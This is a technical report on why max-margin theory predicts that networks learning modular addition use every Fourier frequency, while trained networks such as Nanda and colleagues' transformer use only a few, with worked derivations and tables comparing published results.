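# Gaps between maximum-margin predictions and trained networks in modular addition

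## Modular addition, Fourier frequencies and margins

Modular addition adds two whole numbers, a and b, and takes the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed whole number p, the modulus. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. Machine-learning researchers use modular addition as a test task because it is small enough to examine completely. They can list every possible input, train a neural network on the list, and then work out what each weight contributes to the answer.

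Many different settings of a network's weights add correctly, and which of them training produces is an open question. Mathematicians' prediction often disagrees with experimenters' measurements. The prediction concerns margin, which is roughly how far the correct answer's score exceeds the others in a network of a given size. Experimenters measure the frequencies of the waves that trained networks use to represent numbers.

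### The task and the network

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. An addition table modulo p holds p² examples, one for each pair of numbers, which makes 49 for p = 7 and 12,769 for p = 113. Some experimenters train on the whole table, while others hold part of it back to test whether the network fills in the missing cells. The network receives each number as an abstract symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 lies between 4 and 6. It has to learn the order of the numbers from the table alone.

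The network usually receives each number as a one-hot vector of length p, with a 1 in the position of the number and zeros elsewhere. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, join the vectors for a and b end to end, which gives an input of length 2p. The alternative is a trainable embedding, which maps each number to a vector before the first hidden layer. Training adjusts these vectors along with the other weights.

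A one-hidden-layer network multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function called the activation to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each intermediate number belongs to one neuron, and the number of neurons is the width. The activations relevant here are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the square. With one-hot inputs, the first multiplication just looks up weights. A neuron stores one weight u_a for each possible first number a and one weight v_b for each possible second number b. It adds the weights for the two input numbers, passes the sum through the activation, and adds w_c times the result to the score, or logit, of each candidate answer c. For the square, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, write a neuron's contribution as (u_a + v_b)² w_c, so three lists of p numbers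 fully describe a neuron.

The network is trained with the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over the training examples. If all p candidates have equal logits, the loss is log p.

Weight decay adds a term to the gradient update that shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) write the motion of the weights θ as dθ/dt = −η(∇L + λθ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. A weight shrinks towards zero unless the loss gradient counteracts the decay.

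### How one frequency computes a sum

The numbers 0 to p − 1 can be placed around a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πka/p, where the integer k is the frequency. For k = 1 the numbers sit in their ordinary order, and for k = 2 each step covers twice the angle. Adding two numbers modulo p then corresponds to adding their angles, because a full turn returns to the same point. For odd p, k runs only from 1 to (p−1)/2, because k and p − k give the same cosine wave. There are 3 frequencies for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113. They are called Fourier frequencies because the Fourier transform splits any list of p numbers into a constant and waves of these frequencies.

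When p is prime, a network can add correctly with a single frequency k by giving each candidate answer c the logit cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). This cosine equals 1 when c is the correct sum and is smaller for every other candidate. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this computation in a one-layer transformer they trained on addition modulo 113. A weighted sum of such cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits.

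How does a neuron produce a cosine of a + b when it only ever adds one weight for a to one weight for b? Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked it out by hand for the squared activation:

1. Let the input weights be waves of the same frequency, u_a = cos(2πka/p + φ₁) and v_b = cos(2πkb/p + φ₂), where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves sideways.
2. Squaring u_a + v_b produces the cross term 2u_a v_b. By the product rule for cosines, it contains cos(2πk(a+b)/p + φ₁ + φ₂), a wave in the sum.
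3. Let the output weights be w_c = cos(2πkc/p + φ₃). Multiplying by them and applying the product rule again gives half of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).
4. If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases drop out and the wave peaks at the correct answer.

Squaring also produces unwanted waves in 2a, 2b and a − b. These waves still depend on each neuron's phase, so they largely cancel when many neurons share a frequency but have different phases. This construction therefore needs a group of neurons to produce a clean cosine of one frequency.

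The argument broadly carries over to ReLU. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 23, then replaced the activation without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, the level of random guessing, with the identity or the cube. They explain this by writing ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 term cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases, and the |z|/2 term has an effect similar to the square's.

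### The logit gap, worked out for p = 7

The numbers in this example are original calculations, not published results. The table gives the value of each cosine at the correct answer and at candidates one, two or three steps away in either direction around the circle.

| Frequency | Correct answer | 1 step away | 2 steps away | 3 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
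| k = 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| All three | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the immediate neighbours of the correct answer. They score cos(2π/7) ≈ 0.62, so the correct answer leads by only 1 − cos(2π/7) ≈ 0.38. Frequencies 2 and 3 each give the same lead on their own, but their highest-scoring wrong answers are three and two steps from the correct answer, respectively. Because these wrong answers differ for each frequency, adding the cosines increases the lead considerably. Any two frequencies together give a lead of 1.60. All three give 3.5, because the correct answer scores 3 and every wrong one scores exactly −1/2.

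The sum is −1/2 for every odd p, not just p = 7. For any wrong answer d steps from the correct one, the p numbers cos(2πkd/p), with k running from 0 to p − 1, add up to zero. The k = 0 term is 1, so the other terms add up to −1. The terms for k and p − k are equal, so taking one from each pair gives a sum of −1/2.

Suppose each frequency in a set contributes a cosine of amplitude one to the logits. The set's logit gap is the correct answer's logit minus the largest logit among the wrong answers. A single frequency has a gap of 1 − cos(2π/p), which is about 0.0015 at p = 113. All frequencies together have a gap of p/2, which is 56.5 at the same p.

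*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) models a network's logits as the same sum of height-one cosines. This model is an idealization. He et al. analyzed squared-activation networks that apply the same first-layer weights to both inputs, and in these networks the unwanted waves do not cancel entirely. Even with every frequency present and the phases perfectly balanced, false peaks remain at 2a and 2b, generally half as high above the background as the true peak.

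The logit gap also does not account for how much weight the cosines require. Three cosines of height one require more weight than one such cosine. For a fixed total weight, whether a network does better to spread it over all frequencies or concentrate it on a few depends on how one measures the total.

### Margin, normalized margin and homogeneity

The margin of an actual network corresponds to the logit gap. On one example, it is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit. The margin on the training set is the smallest of these differences. If this margin is positive, the network gets every training example right.

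Training continues after the network gets every answer right. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that a network whose correct answers have only slightly higher logits than the alternatives can have a loss close to log p, the same as a network that gives every candidate equal probability. Once the margin is positive, the network can easily lower the loss by making all its weights larger. The predictions stay the same, but the logits move apart and the probabilities of the correct answers rise towards 1.

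How fast the logits grow depends on the architecture. A network is homogeneous of degree ν if multiplying all its weights by a positive number s multiplies every logit by s^ν. The degree comes from counting how often s appears on the way from input to output:

- In a one-hot ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases (constants that some networks add to their sums), the first layer contributes one factor of s. ReLU passes it through unchanged and the second layer contributes another, so the degree is 2.
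- With the squared activation, the first layer's factor becomes s². The second layer brings the total to s³, so the degree is 3. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, accordingly call this network 3-homogeneous.
- A trainable embedding is one more set of weights in the product. In a ReLU network it raises the degree by one, from 2 to 3, and so does a second hidden layer. In a network with the squared activation, the embedding's factor sits inside the square, so it adds two and the degree goes from 3 to 5.

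A network with an output bias is not homogeneous, because scaling every parameter by s multiplies the bias by only s and the rest of the logit by a higher power of s. Lyu and Li (2019) show in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that a bias-free ReLU network is homogeneous, with degree equal to its number of weight layers.

Comparing raw margins between networks is meaningless because scaling the weights alone can make a positive margin arbitrarily large. The normalized margin removes this effect by measuring the margin after the weights are rescaled so that their norm, a single number for their overall size, equals one. The most common norm is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. For a homogeneous network, the normalized margin equals the original margin divided by the norm raised to the power ν. A one-hot ReLU network with margin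 1 and norm 10 has a normalized margin of 1/10² = 1/100. Doubling its weights gives margin 4 and norm 20, so the normalized margin is still 4/20² = 1/100.

A max-margin solution is a network with the largest possible normalized margin. Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Where Do Features Come From?*, describe it as the network that reaches a required margin on every example with the smallest total norm. This description suggests why weight decay might lead to a max-margin solution. Without weight decay, the loss can keep falling as the logits grow, but weight decay penalizes every increase in norm, which favours networks that get more margin out of the same norm. This is an intuition, not a proof, and it doesn't specify the norm, the architecture or the set of examples, any of which can change which network is the max-margin solution.

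### Prediction and observation

Many of the trained networks in this literature come from studies of grokking, Power and colleagues' name for delayed generalization. A network that groks fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on held-out examples only much later, often abruptly. Weight decay tends to make grokking happen sooner, but the definition doesn't require it. Gromov obtained grokking from plain gradient descent with no regularization, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which the delay persists without weight decay.

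Morwani and colleagues proved that a max-margin solution for modular addition uses all (p−1)/2 frequencies, yet the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed relied on 5 out of 56. Training may have stopped too early or settled on a worse solution, but the gap may also reflect differences between the two setups. The proof covers one-hot networks with one hidden layer and squared activation, on the complete addition table, and it measures size by the L2,3 norm, which treats each neuron's weights as a group. The transformer had a trainable embedding, attention and ReLU, and was trained on 30% of the table with ordinary weight decay. The proof doesn't establish that the max-margin solution under those conditions also uses all 56 frequencies.

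Architecture alone seems to strongly affect how many frequencies a network learns. McCracken and colleagues found close to the full set of frequencies in one-hot networks with one hidden layer, but only a few once they added a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer. They wrote that they did not know what caused the difference.

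## The theorem that the largest-margin network uses every frequency

The prediction that every frequency should appear comes from Theorem 7 of Morwani and colleagues (Theorem 5 in the conference version). The theorem gives the largest normalized margin that one kind of network can have and describes every network that reaches it. Its proof also shows which assumptions force all the frequencies to appear.

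### What the theorem states

The theorem applies to bias-free networks with one hidden layer, squared activation and one-hot inputs, on the full addition table for a prime p greater than 2. The network needs at least 4(p−1) neurons (280 for p = 71 and 448 for p = 113), and the size of its weights is measured by the L2,3 norm. Each neuron has three lists of weights, written here as u(a), v(b) and w(c).

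The L2,3 norm of a network is the cube root of the sum of its neurons' cubed norms, where a neuron's norm is the L2 norm of its 3p weights. Among networks with the same L2 norm, the L2,3 norm is smaller when the weight is spread over many small neurons than when it is concentrated in one large neuron. For example, two neurons of norm 1 have the same L2 norm as a single neuron of norm √2, about 1.41. The pair's L2,3 norm is only 2^(1/3), about 1.26, while the single neuron's is still 1.41.

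Under these conditions, the largest normalized margin is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p−1)),

which is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 71. The number is small because it refers to a network with norm one. A max-margin network with norm 50 would have an actual margin of 50³ × 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, or about 58.

Every network that reaches γ* has two properties:

1. Each neuron has the form that Gromov worked out by hand: u, v and w are cosine waves of one frequency, with phases that satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. All three waves also have the same amplitude λ.
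2. Each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

No other kind of neuron achieves as large a margin. The network could fit the table without any such waves, for instance by memorizing each cell, but its margin would be smaller.

### A network and a distribution that certify each other

The margin is hard to maximize directly because it involves a minimum and a maximum, neither of which splits into separate contributions from each neuron. It is the smallest lead over p² examples, where each lead is the correct logit minus the highest of the p − 1 wrong logits. Morwani and colleagues replace both the minimum and the maximum with averages, which do split, and then find a network for which the replacement makes no difference.

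They begin with the minimum. Let q be a distribution over the examples, meaning a set of non-negative weights that add up to one. A network's smallest lead can never exceed its average lead under q. Now suppose that a network θ* and a distribution q* satisfy two conditions:

- No network with norm at most one has a larger average lead under q* than θ* has.
- q* gives weight only to examples on which θ* has its smallest lead.

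Then θ* is a max-margin solution. Any other network's smallest lead is at most its average lead under q*. By the first condition, that average is at most the average lead of θ*, which equals the smallest lead of θ* by the second condition. Morwani and colleagues call θ* and q* a certificate pair. For modular addition, they choose q* to be uniform over all p² examples because the addition table is symmetric.

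They treat the highest wrong logit similarly. The class-weighted margin compares the correct logit with a weighted average of the wrong ones. For modular addition, each wrong answer gets weight 1/(p−1). An average cannot exceed the highest value, so the class-weighted margin is at least as large as the ordinary margin. With these weights, the two margins are equal only if all the wrong logits are equal.

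The first remaining task is to find the largest average class-weighted margin of any network with norm one, which is an upper limit on the ordinary margin. The second is to build a network that reaches this limit, has the same lead on every example and gives every wrong answer the same logit.

### The best single neuron

A network's average class-weighted margin is the sum of its neurons' contributions. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by r multiplies its contribution by r³. Let G be the largest contribution that a neuron of norm one can make. A network whose neurons have norms r₁, r₂ and so on then has an average class-weighted margin of at most G(r₁³ + r₂³ + …). If the network's L2,3 norm is at most one, so is the sum in brackets, and the average class-weighted margin is at most G. A network can reach G only if every neuron with nonzero weights is a scaled copy of a norm-one neuron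 that contributes G.

To find what a best neuron looks like, we can expand the square into u(a)² + v(b)² + 2u(a)v(b). The term u(a)² contributes nothing to the average lead because, for a fixed a, the correct answer a + b takes every value once as b varies, so the term raises correct and wrong logits equally on average. The same applies to v(b)², so only 2u(a)v(b)w(c) contributes.

Morwani and colleagues express this remaining term through the Fourier transforms û, v̂ and ŵ. The complex number û(j) records the size and phase of the wave with frequency j in the list u. The neuron's average class-weighted margin is

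2 / ((p−1)p²) × Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j),

where the sum runs over j from 1 to p − 1, so that each frequency k appears twice, as k and as p − k. Every term multiplies the strengths of the same frequency in all three lists. A wave in u that is missing from v or w therefore adds nothing to the margin but still uses up norm.

Three choices maximize the sum for a neuron of norm one:

1. **Phases.** Each pair of terms is largest when the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w. Changing phases doesn't change the norm, so this costs nothing.
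2. **Balance.** For a fixed sum of squares, the product of three strengths is largest when all three are equal. The best neuron therefore splits its squared norm equally among u, v and w.
3. **Concentration.** After the first two choices, a frequency that receives a share s of the squared norm contributes in proportion to s^(3/2). Because the exponent is greater than one, putting everything on a single frequency gives the largest sum. By an original calculation, an even split between two frequencies yields only 71% of that maximum, and an even split among n frequencies yields 1/√n of it.

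The third step explains why each neuron uses a single frequency. It doesn't favour any particular one, because the formula treats them all alike.

An original recalculation from one such neuron confirms the theorem's margin:

1. A cosine wave of amplitude λ on p points has a squared norm of λ²p/2. Three such waves must add up to 1, so λ² = 2/(3p). At p = 71, λ is about 0.097.
2. Take the product 2u(a)v(b)w(c) for a candidate c that lies d steps from the correct answer, and average it over all a and b. Only the wave in a + b − c survives, and the average is (λ³/2) cos(2πkd/p).
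3. The correct answer has d = 0 and an average of λ³/2. The cosines for the p − 1 wrong answers add up to −1, so their mean is −(λ³/2)/(p−1).
4. The difference is (λ³/2) × p/(p−1). Substituting λ gives √(2/27) / (√p (p−1)), exactly as in the theorem.

### Why no frequency can be missing

A single best neuron reaches the limit on average, but it cannot do modular addition because its logits for the wrong answers are far from equal. The second task is to combine such neurons into a network that reaches the limit on every example.

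Morwani and colleagues first build neurons whose combined output is cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), with no extra terms, for one frequency k. They expand this cosine into four products, such as cos(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) cos(2πkc/p). Two neurons produce each product through the identity (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, in which the x² and y² terms cancel. Each frequency therefore takes eight neurons, and all (p−1)/2 frequencies take 4(p−1), the width in the theorem.

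They then add the cosines of all frequencies, giving each the same height. Every wrong answer gets the same logit, and the lead is the same on every example, so the network and the uniform distribution are each optimal given the other. The paper gives the sum of the height-one cosines on wrong answers as 0, but it is −1/2, as in the example with p = 7. The error doesn't affect the proof, which only requires the wrong logits to be equal.

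A width of 4(p−1) is sufficient but not necessary. By an original calculation, six neurons per frequency also produce a clean cosine if neuron i, for i from 0 to 5, has phases φ₁ = iπ/3, φ₂ = 4iπ/3 and φ₃ = 5iπ/3, so the theorem also holds for 3(p−1) neurons. Its conclusions can fail far below that width. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training does not in general align a single ReLU neuron with one frequency, though this case is outside the theorem's range.

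So far, the argument shows only that one max-margin network uses all frequencies. To extend it to every max-margin network, suppose a network has margin γ* but its wrong logits differ on some example. On that example, the correct logit leads the average wrong logit by more than γ*, and on every other example it leads by at least γ*. The average class-weighted margin would then exceed γ*, which is impossible because γ* is its upper limit. So in every max-margin network, all the wrong logits tie and the correct logit leads them by exactly γ* on every example.

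Such logits are flat as a function of the candidate c, except for a spike at the correct answer. The Fourier transform of a spike contains every frequency with equal strength. Each neuron supplies only its own frequency, so every frequency needs at least one neuron. If frequency k were missing from the full sum of height-one cosines, the wrong logits would be −1/2 − cos(2πkd/p), which changes with the distance d.

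The same reasoning gives a stronger condition than the theorem does. All the cosines must have the same height, so the sum of the neurons' cubed norms must be the same at every frequency. The number of neurons can still differ between frequencies.

The margin a network loses by leaving frequencies out can be calculated from the logit gap, though the theorem does not give it. Suppose a network produces clean cosines of equal height for n frequencies and has an L2,3 norm of one. Its margin, as a fraction of γ*, is then (p−1)/p times the logit gap divided by n. The table shows original calculations with this formula.

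| Modulus | Frequencies used | Share of the maximum margin |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 of 3 | 32% |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 69% |
| 7 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| 71 | 1 of 35 | 0.4% |
| 71 | 34 of 35 | 97% |
| 71 | 35 of 35 | 100% |

A network modulo 71 can thus come within 3% of the maximum margin without using all 35 frequencies, although reaching the exact maximum requires all of them.

McCracken and colleagues also proved that, if the neurons have learned waves, a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough for a logit margin that grows at least in proportion to log p. The probability of wrong answers then shrinks as a power of p. They agree that the maximum margin requires all frequencies, but a network can give confident answers with far fewer.

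### Why the norm's exponent must match the degree

The proof depends on the 3 in the L2,3 norm. More generally, an L2,b norm raises each neuron's L2 norm, r_i, to the power b before adding. For a network of homogeneity degree ν, maximizing the average class-weighted margin means making the sum of r_i^ν as large as possible while keeping the sum of r_i^b at or below one.

- **If b = ν**, the two sums are the same, so every division of the norm among best neurons gives the same average. The network can spread its norm over all frequencies at no cost, and this makes the wrong logits tie.
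- **If b is smaller than ν**, concentration wins. With the L2 norm and squared activation, b is 2 and ν is 3. One neuron with all the norm gives a sum of 1, while n equal neurons give only 1/√n. The best average comes from a single neuron, whose wrong logits cannot tie, so this route to a certificate fails.
- **If b is larger than ν**, the sum is largest when all neurons have equal norms, which again restricts how the network can combine them.

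Morwani and colleagues write that their analysis can also find the best neuron norms for other exponents, but that "we would not get the same flexibility to build" a network with the same lead on every example. They set b equal to ν for this reason. The remark is about their proof method and does not settle how many frequencies a max-margin solution uses under the L2 norm.

Edelman and colleagues call L2,3 the "natural" norm for squared activations, in the same technical sense that L2 is natural for ReLU. A ReLU network with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer has degree 2, which matches the exponent of the L2 norm. The theorem still doesn't cover this network, because the formula for the best neuron relies on expanding a square.

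Training with an L2,3 penalty also differs from ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights by the same percentage at each step. A penalty on the sum of cubed neuron norms shrinks a neuron with twice the norm by twice the percentage.

### Experiments under the theorem's conditions

Colin Wei and colleagues proved that the network with the lowest penalized loss approaches the maximum margin as the penalty weakens toward zero. Morwani and colleagues tested whether gradient descent reaches that margin in practice. They trained networks with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71, using all 5,041 examples, for 40,000 steps. The loss gradient shrinks exponentially late in training, so they doubled the learning rate every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 10,000, raising it from 0.05 to 51.2.

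With the squared activation and an L2,3 penalty of strength 10⁻⁴, the normalized margin approached the predicted maximum. Edelman and colleagues measured each neuron's purity as the share of its Fourier power (the squared strength of its waves) at its strongest frequency. This share was almost exactly 1 for all neurons. The neurons were also spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies, which is important evidence because a margin near the maximum would not by itself rule out a missing frequency. The same pattern appeared modulo 23, where the formula gives a maximum margin of about 2.6 × 10⁻³.

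The ReLU network trained with an ordinary L2 penalty of the same strength also used every frequency, again almost evenly. Its neurons were less pure, with about 90% of their power at the strongest frequency. Edelman and colleagues suspect that the ReLU activation prevents the weights from forming smooth waves. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), which restates the theorem, likewise describes the wave solution as exact for squared activations.

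The squared-activation network's results support the theorem where all its conditions hold. The ReLU result suggests that full frequency coverage also occurs outside those conditions, but it has no matching proof. The reported runs changed the activation and the penalty together, so they don't show what ordinary weight decay would do to a squared-activation network.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) later reported similar patterns in two-layer networks trained on every input pair of a generalized modular addition task. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, its output phase matched the sum of its input phases, and the neurons covered the frequencies evenly.

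### Sums of more numbers and other groups

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers modulo p. They replaced the square with the k-th power, which raises the homogeneity degree to k + 1, and accordingly used the L2,k+1 norm. The largest normalized margin becomes

γ* = 2(k!) / ((2k+2)^((k+1)/2) (p−1) p^((k−1)/2)).

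For k = 2 this reduces to the formula of Morwani and colleagues, and for k = 3 it equals 3/(16p(p−1)). Every max-margin network again has one frequency per neuron and uses all frequencies. The width in the theorem is 2^(2k−2) (p−1), which quadruples with each additional input, although Li and colleagues note that fewer neurons may be enough. They tested the prediction at exactly this width:

| Numbers added (k) | Norm | Width in the theorem | Modulus tested | Neurons |
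|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | L2,4 | 16(p−1) | 97 | 1,536 |
| 4 | L2,5 | 64(p−1) | 47 | 2,944 |
| 5 | L2,6 | 256(p−1) | 23 | 5,632 |

In all three cases, each neuron in the trained networks responded almost entirely to a single frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over all frequencies. Li and colleagues trained on only half of the possible inputs, whereas the theorem assumes all of them. So a network can use every frequency without training on every input, at least when half of the inputs still amount to hundreds of thousands of examples or more.

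Morwani and colleagues also generalized their result from modular addition to other groups. A group is a set with a reversible rule for combining two elements into a third. For example, the 120 permutations of five objects form a group. In the general result, representations play the role of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination.

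For permutations, equal weights on all the wrong answers no longer work. The same representation would be best for every neuron, and it only distinguishes even permutations from odd ones, which isn't enough to identify the answer. Morwani and colleagues instead choose unequal weights that make all non-trivial representations equally good. The proof then works as long as none of these weights is negative, which is true for permutations of up to five objects. In those cases, the max-margin network uses every non-trivial representation. A network with 2,000 neurons trained on permutations of five objects approached the predicted margin, and each neuron used a single representation.

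For general finite groups, they found that each neuron of a max-margin network still uses one representation, but the network may use only some of the group's representations. In that case, only some of the wrong answers tie for the highest wrong logit. A max-margin solution can therefore omit representations even when the norm's exponent matches the homogeneity degree and the dataset is complete.

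## How many frequencies trained networks use

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 is the best-known network that leaves out most frequencies. Later studies, with other architectures, moduli and training settings, found networks that use anywhere from one frequency to all of them.

### Five frequencies out of 56

A transformer turns each input symbol into a vector, moves information between symbols through attention, and then applies a hidden layer. Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with embedding vectors of length 128, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. They gave it the sequence "a b =" and read the answer at the equals sign.

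The network trained for 40,000 steps on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, with all of the training pairs used in every step. The optimizer was AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately from the loss gradient. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay was 1, so the decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step.

A Fourier transform of the trained embedding showed substantial strength at six frequencies. Only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) played a significant part in the later layers, and Nanda and colleagues called these the key frequencies. The most direct evidence is that waves at these five frequencies reproduced the matrix that converts the hidden neurons' outputs into logits with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

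They then removed frequencies from the trained network, a procedure known as ablation, and measured the loss again:

- Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm.
- Removing everything except the key frequencies from the logits lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.
- Removing the key frequencies from the hidden layer's output raised the loss to 5.27. That is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability, which results in a loss of 4.73.

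The other frequencies therefore added only a little noise. The paper's introduction describes them as 95% of all frequencies, but 51 out of 56 is 91%.

A network with only five frequencies can have a fairly large margin. This report calculates that the sum of cosines of height one at the five key frequencies has a logit gap of 2.41, about 1,600 times the gap of a single frequency. In the theorem's setting, a network limited to these five frequencies could reach 48% of the maximum margin, but this figure doesn't apply to the transformer.

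Four more runs from different random seeds ended with three or four key frequencies each, and the sets differed from run to run. Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and found two to five key frequencies when training on 40% to 90% of the pairs, so even training on 90% of the pairs did not produce the missing frequencies. The count was similarly low in two-layer transformers and for the moduli 53 and 109.

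### How architecture, modulus and depth change the count

McCracken and colleagues compared architectures directly on moduli from 59 to 66, which have between 29 and 33 frequencies. Every network had 1,024 neurons per hidden layer and trained on 90% of the pairs, with the same learning rate and an L2 penalty of 10⁻⁵.

McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer learned about n/2 frequencies for modulus n, which is close to all of them. The count fell to a small fraction of that when they added a trainable embedding of length 128 before the hidden layer. It also fell when they kept the one-hot inputs but used two, three or four hidden layers. They think the embedding explains why earlier studies found only three to seven frequencies in networks with one hidden layer, including the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

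Their description of this comparison doesn't give the number of seeds, but in another experiment they trained networks from 100,000 random seeds on modulus 91. Each of the 45 possible frequencies appeared about 10,000 times. By this report's calculation, each network therefore used 4.5 frequencies on average, or a tenth of the total. The frequencies were also about equally common for the prime modulus 89. But the 5,000 networks they trained on modulus 66 favoured frequencies that share a factor with the modulus.

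Attention does not seem to cause the low count. McCracken and colleagues found few frequencies in transformers with learned attention, transformers with fixed, uniform attention, and embedding networks without attention. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) reports that during training, in models with a trainable embedding, a few frequencies separate from the rest, whose strength quickly falls to zero.

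To measure how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention on 21 moduli from 3 to 4,999, and transformers on moduli from 7 to 4,013. Curves proportional to the logarithm of the modulus fitted the counts very closely. At modulus 91, the average count was 4.5, which matches the natural logarithm of 91. If the count equalled the natural logarithm at every modulus, it would be 8.5 at modulus 4,999, where 2,499 frequencies are available. The gap between these networks and the theorem's prediction therefore widens quickly as the modulus grows.

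It's not clear how much of this growth is due to the modulus, because the training settings changed with it. For the networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues reduced the weight decay 10,000-fold, from 0.005 at modulus 3 to 5 × 10⁻⁷ at modulus 4,999. They also lowered the learning rate a hundredfold and widened the hidden layer in proportion to the modulus. The logarithmic fit describes networks tuned separately for each modulus, and a fixed weight decay might produce a different curve.

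McCracken and colleagues also varied the depth, using ten learning rates and weight decays from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³, with ten seeds for each combination. Adding layers reduced the number of frequencies in almost every combination, but only slightly once the count was already small. The loss and the margin also improved. They suggest that later layers repeat the first layer's computation, which raises the correct logit without requiring new frequencies. However, they measured raw margins, which grow whenever the weights grow, so the results don't show whether deeper networks come closer to the largest normalized margin.

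### One-hot networks trained in 2026

Three studies from 2026 support the finding that one-hot networks with one hidden layer use all or nearly all frequencies.

He et al. trained 512 ReLU neurons on the full addition table modulo 23, using AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Each neuron converged to one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. They report the same pattern for other moduli if the network is wide enough and properly optimized.

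*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* studies networks with squared activation trained on a complete table by projected gradient flow, which changes only the directions of each neuron's weight vectors and keeps their norms fixed. For commutative groups, which include modular addition, the paper proves that a neuron with uniformly random initial directions is equally likely to end up with any of the frequencies. A wide network will therefore almost certainly cover them all. This result involves no weight decay, so full coverage alone is not evidence that weight decay has led a network to the max-margin solution.

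The training settings in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) are the closest to the transformer's. Swaroop trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97, using the same optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and share of pairs as Nanda and colleagues, but with one-hot inputs and no embedding or attention. Across 15 seeds, the neurons' strongest frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all 48 frequencies.

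This result pools Swaroop's 15 networks, and a pooled distribution can be even when each network uses only a few frequencies, as with the 100,000 networks of McCracken and colleagues. With only 15 networks, though, if each had used five frequencies chosen at random, about nine of the 48 would be missing from the pooled data, by this report's own calculation. The roughly even spread therefore suggests that the individual networks used far more than five.

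The table compares the published counts.

| Source and modulus | Hidden layers and activation | Input | Optimizer and penalty | Pairs used in training | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, 113 | One-layer transformer, ReLU | Embedding | AdamW, weight decay 1 | 30% | 3–5 of 56 |
| Nanda and colleagues, 113 | One-layer transformer, ReLU | Embedding | AdamW, weight decay 1 | 40–90% | 2–5 of 56 |
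| Nanda and colleagues, 113 | Two-layer transformer, ReLU | Embedding | AdamW, weight decay 1 | 30% | 3–5 of 56 |
| Nanda and colleagues, 53 | One-layer transformer, ReLU | Embedding | AdamW, weight decay 5 | 30% | 3–4 of 26 |
| Nanda and colleagues, 109 | One-layer transformer, ReLU | Embedding | AdamW, weight decay 1 | 30% | 4–5 of 54 |
| Nanda and colleagues, 113 | One-layer transformer, ReLU | Embedding | AdamW, dropout instead of weight decay | 30% | 5–9 of 56 |
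| McCracken and colleagues, 59–66 | One, ReLU | Embedding | Adam, L2 penalty 10⁻⁵ | 90% | A few of 29–33 |
| McCracken and colleagues, 59–66 | Two to four, ReLU | One-hot | Adam, L2 penalty 10⁻⁵ | 90% | A few of 29–33 |
| McCracken and colleagues, 59–66 | One, ReLU | One-hot | Adam, L2 penalty 10⁻⁵ | 90% | Nearly all of 29–33 |
| Swaroop, 97 | One, ReLU | One-hot | AdamW, weight decay 1 | 30% | Spread over all 48 |
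| He and colleagues, 23 | One, ReLU | One-hot | AdamW | 100% | 11 of 11 |
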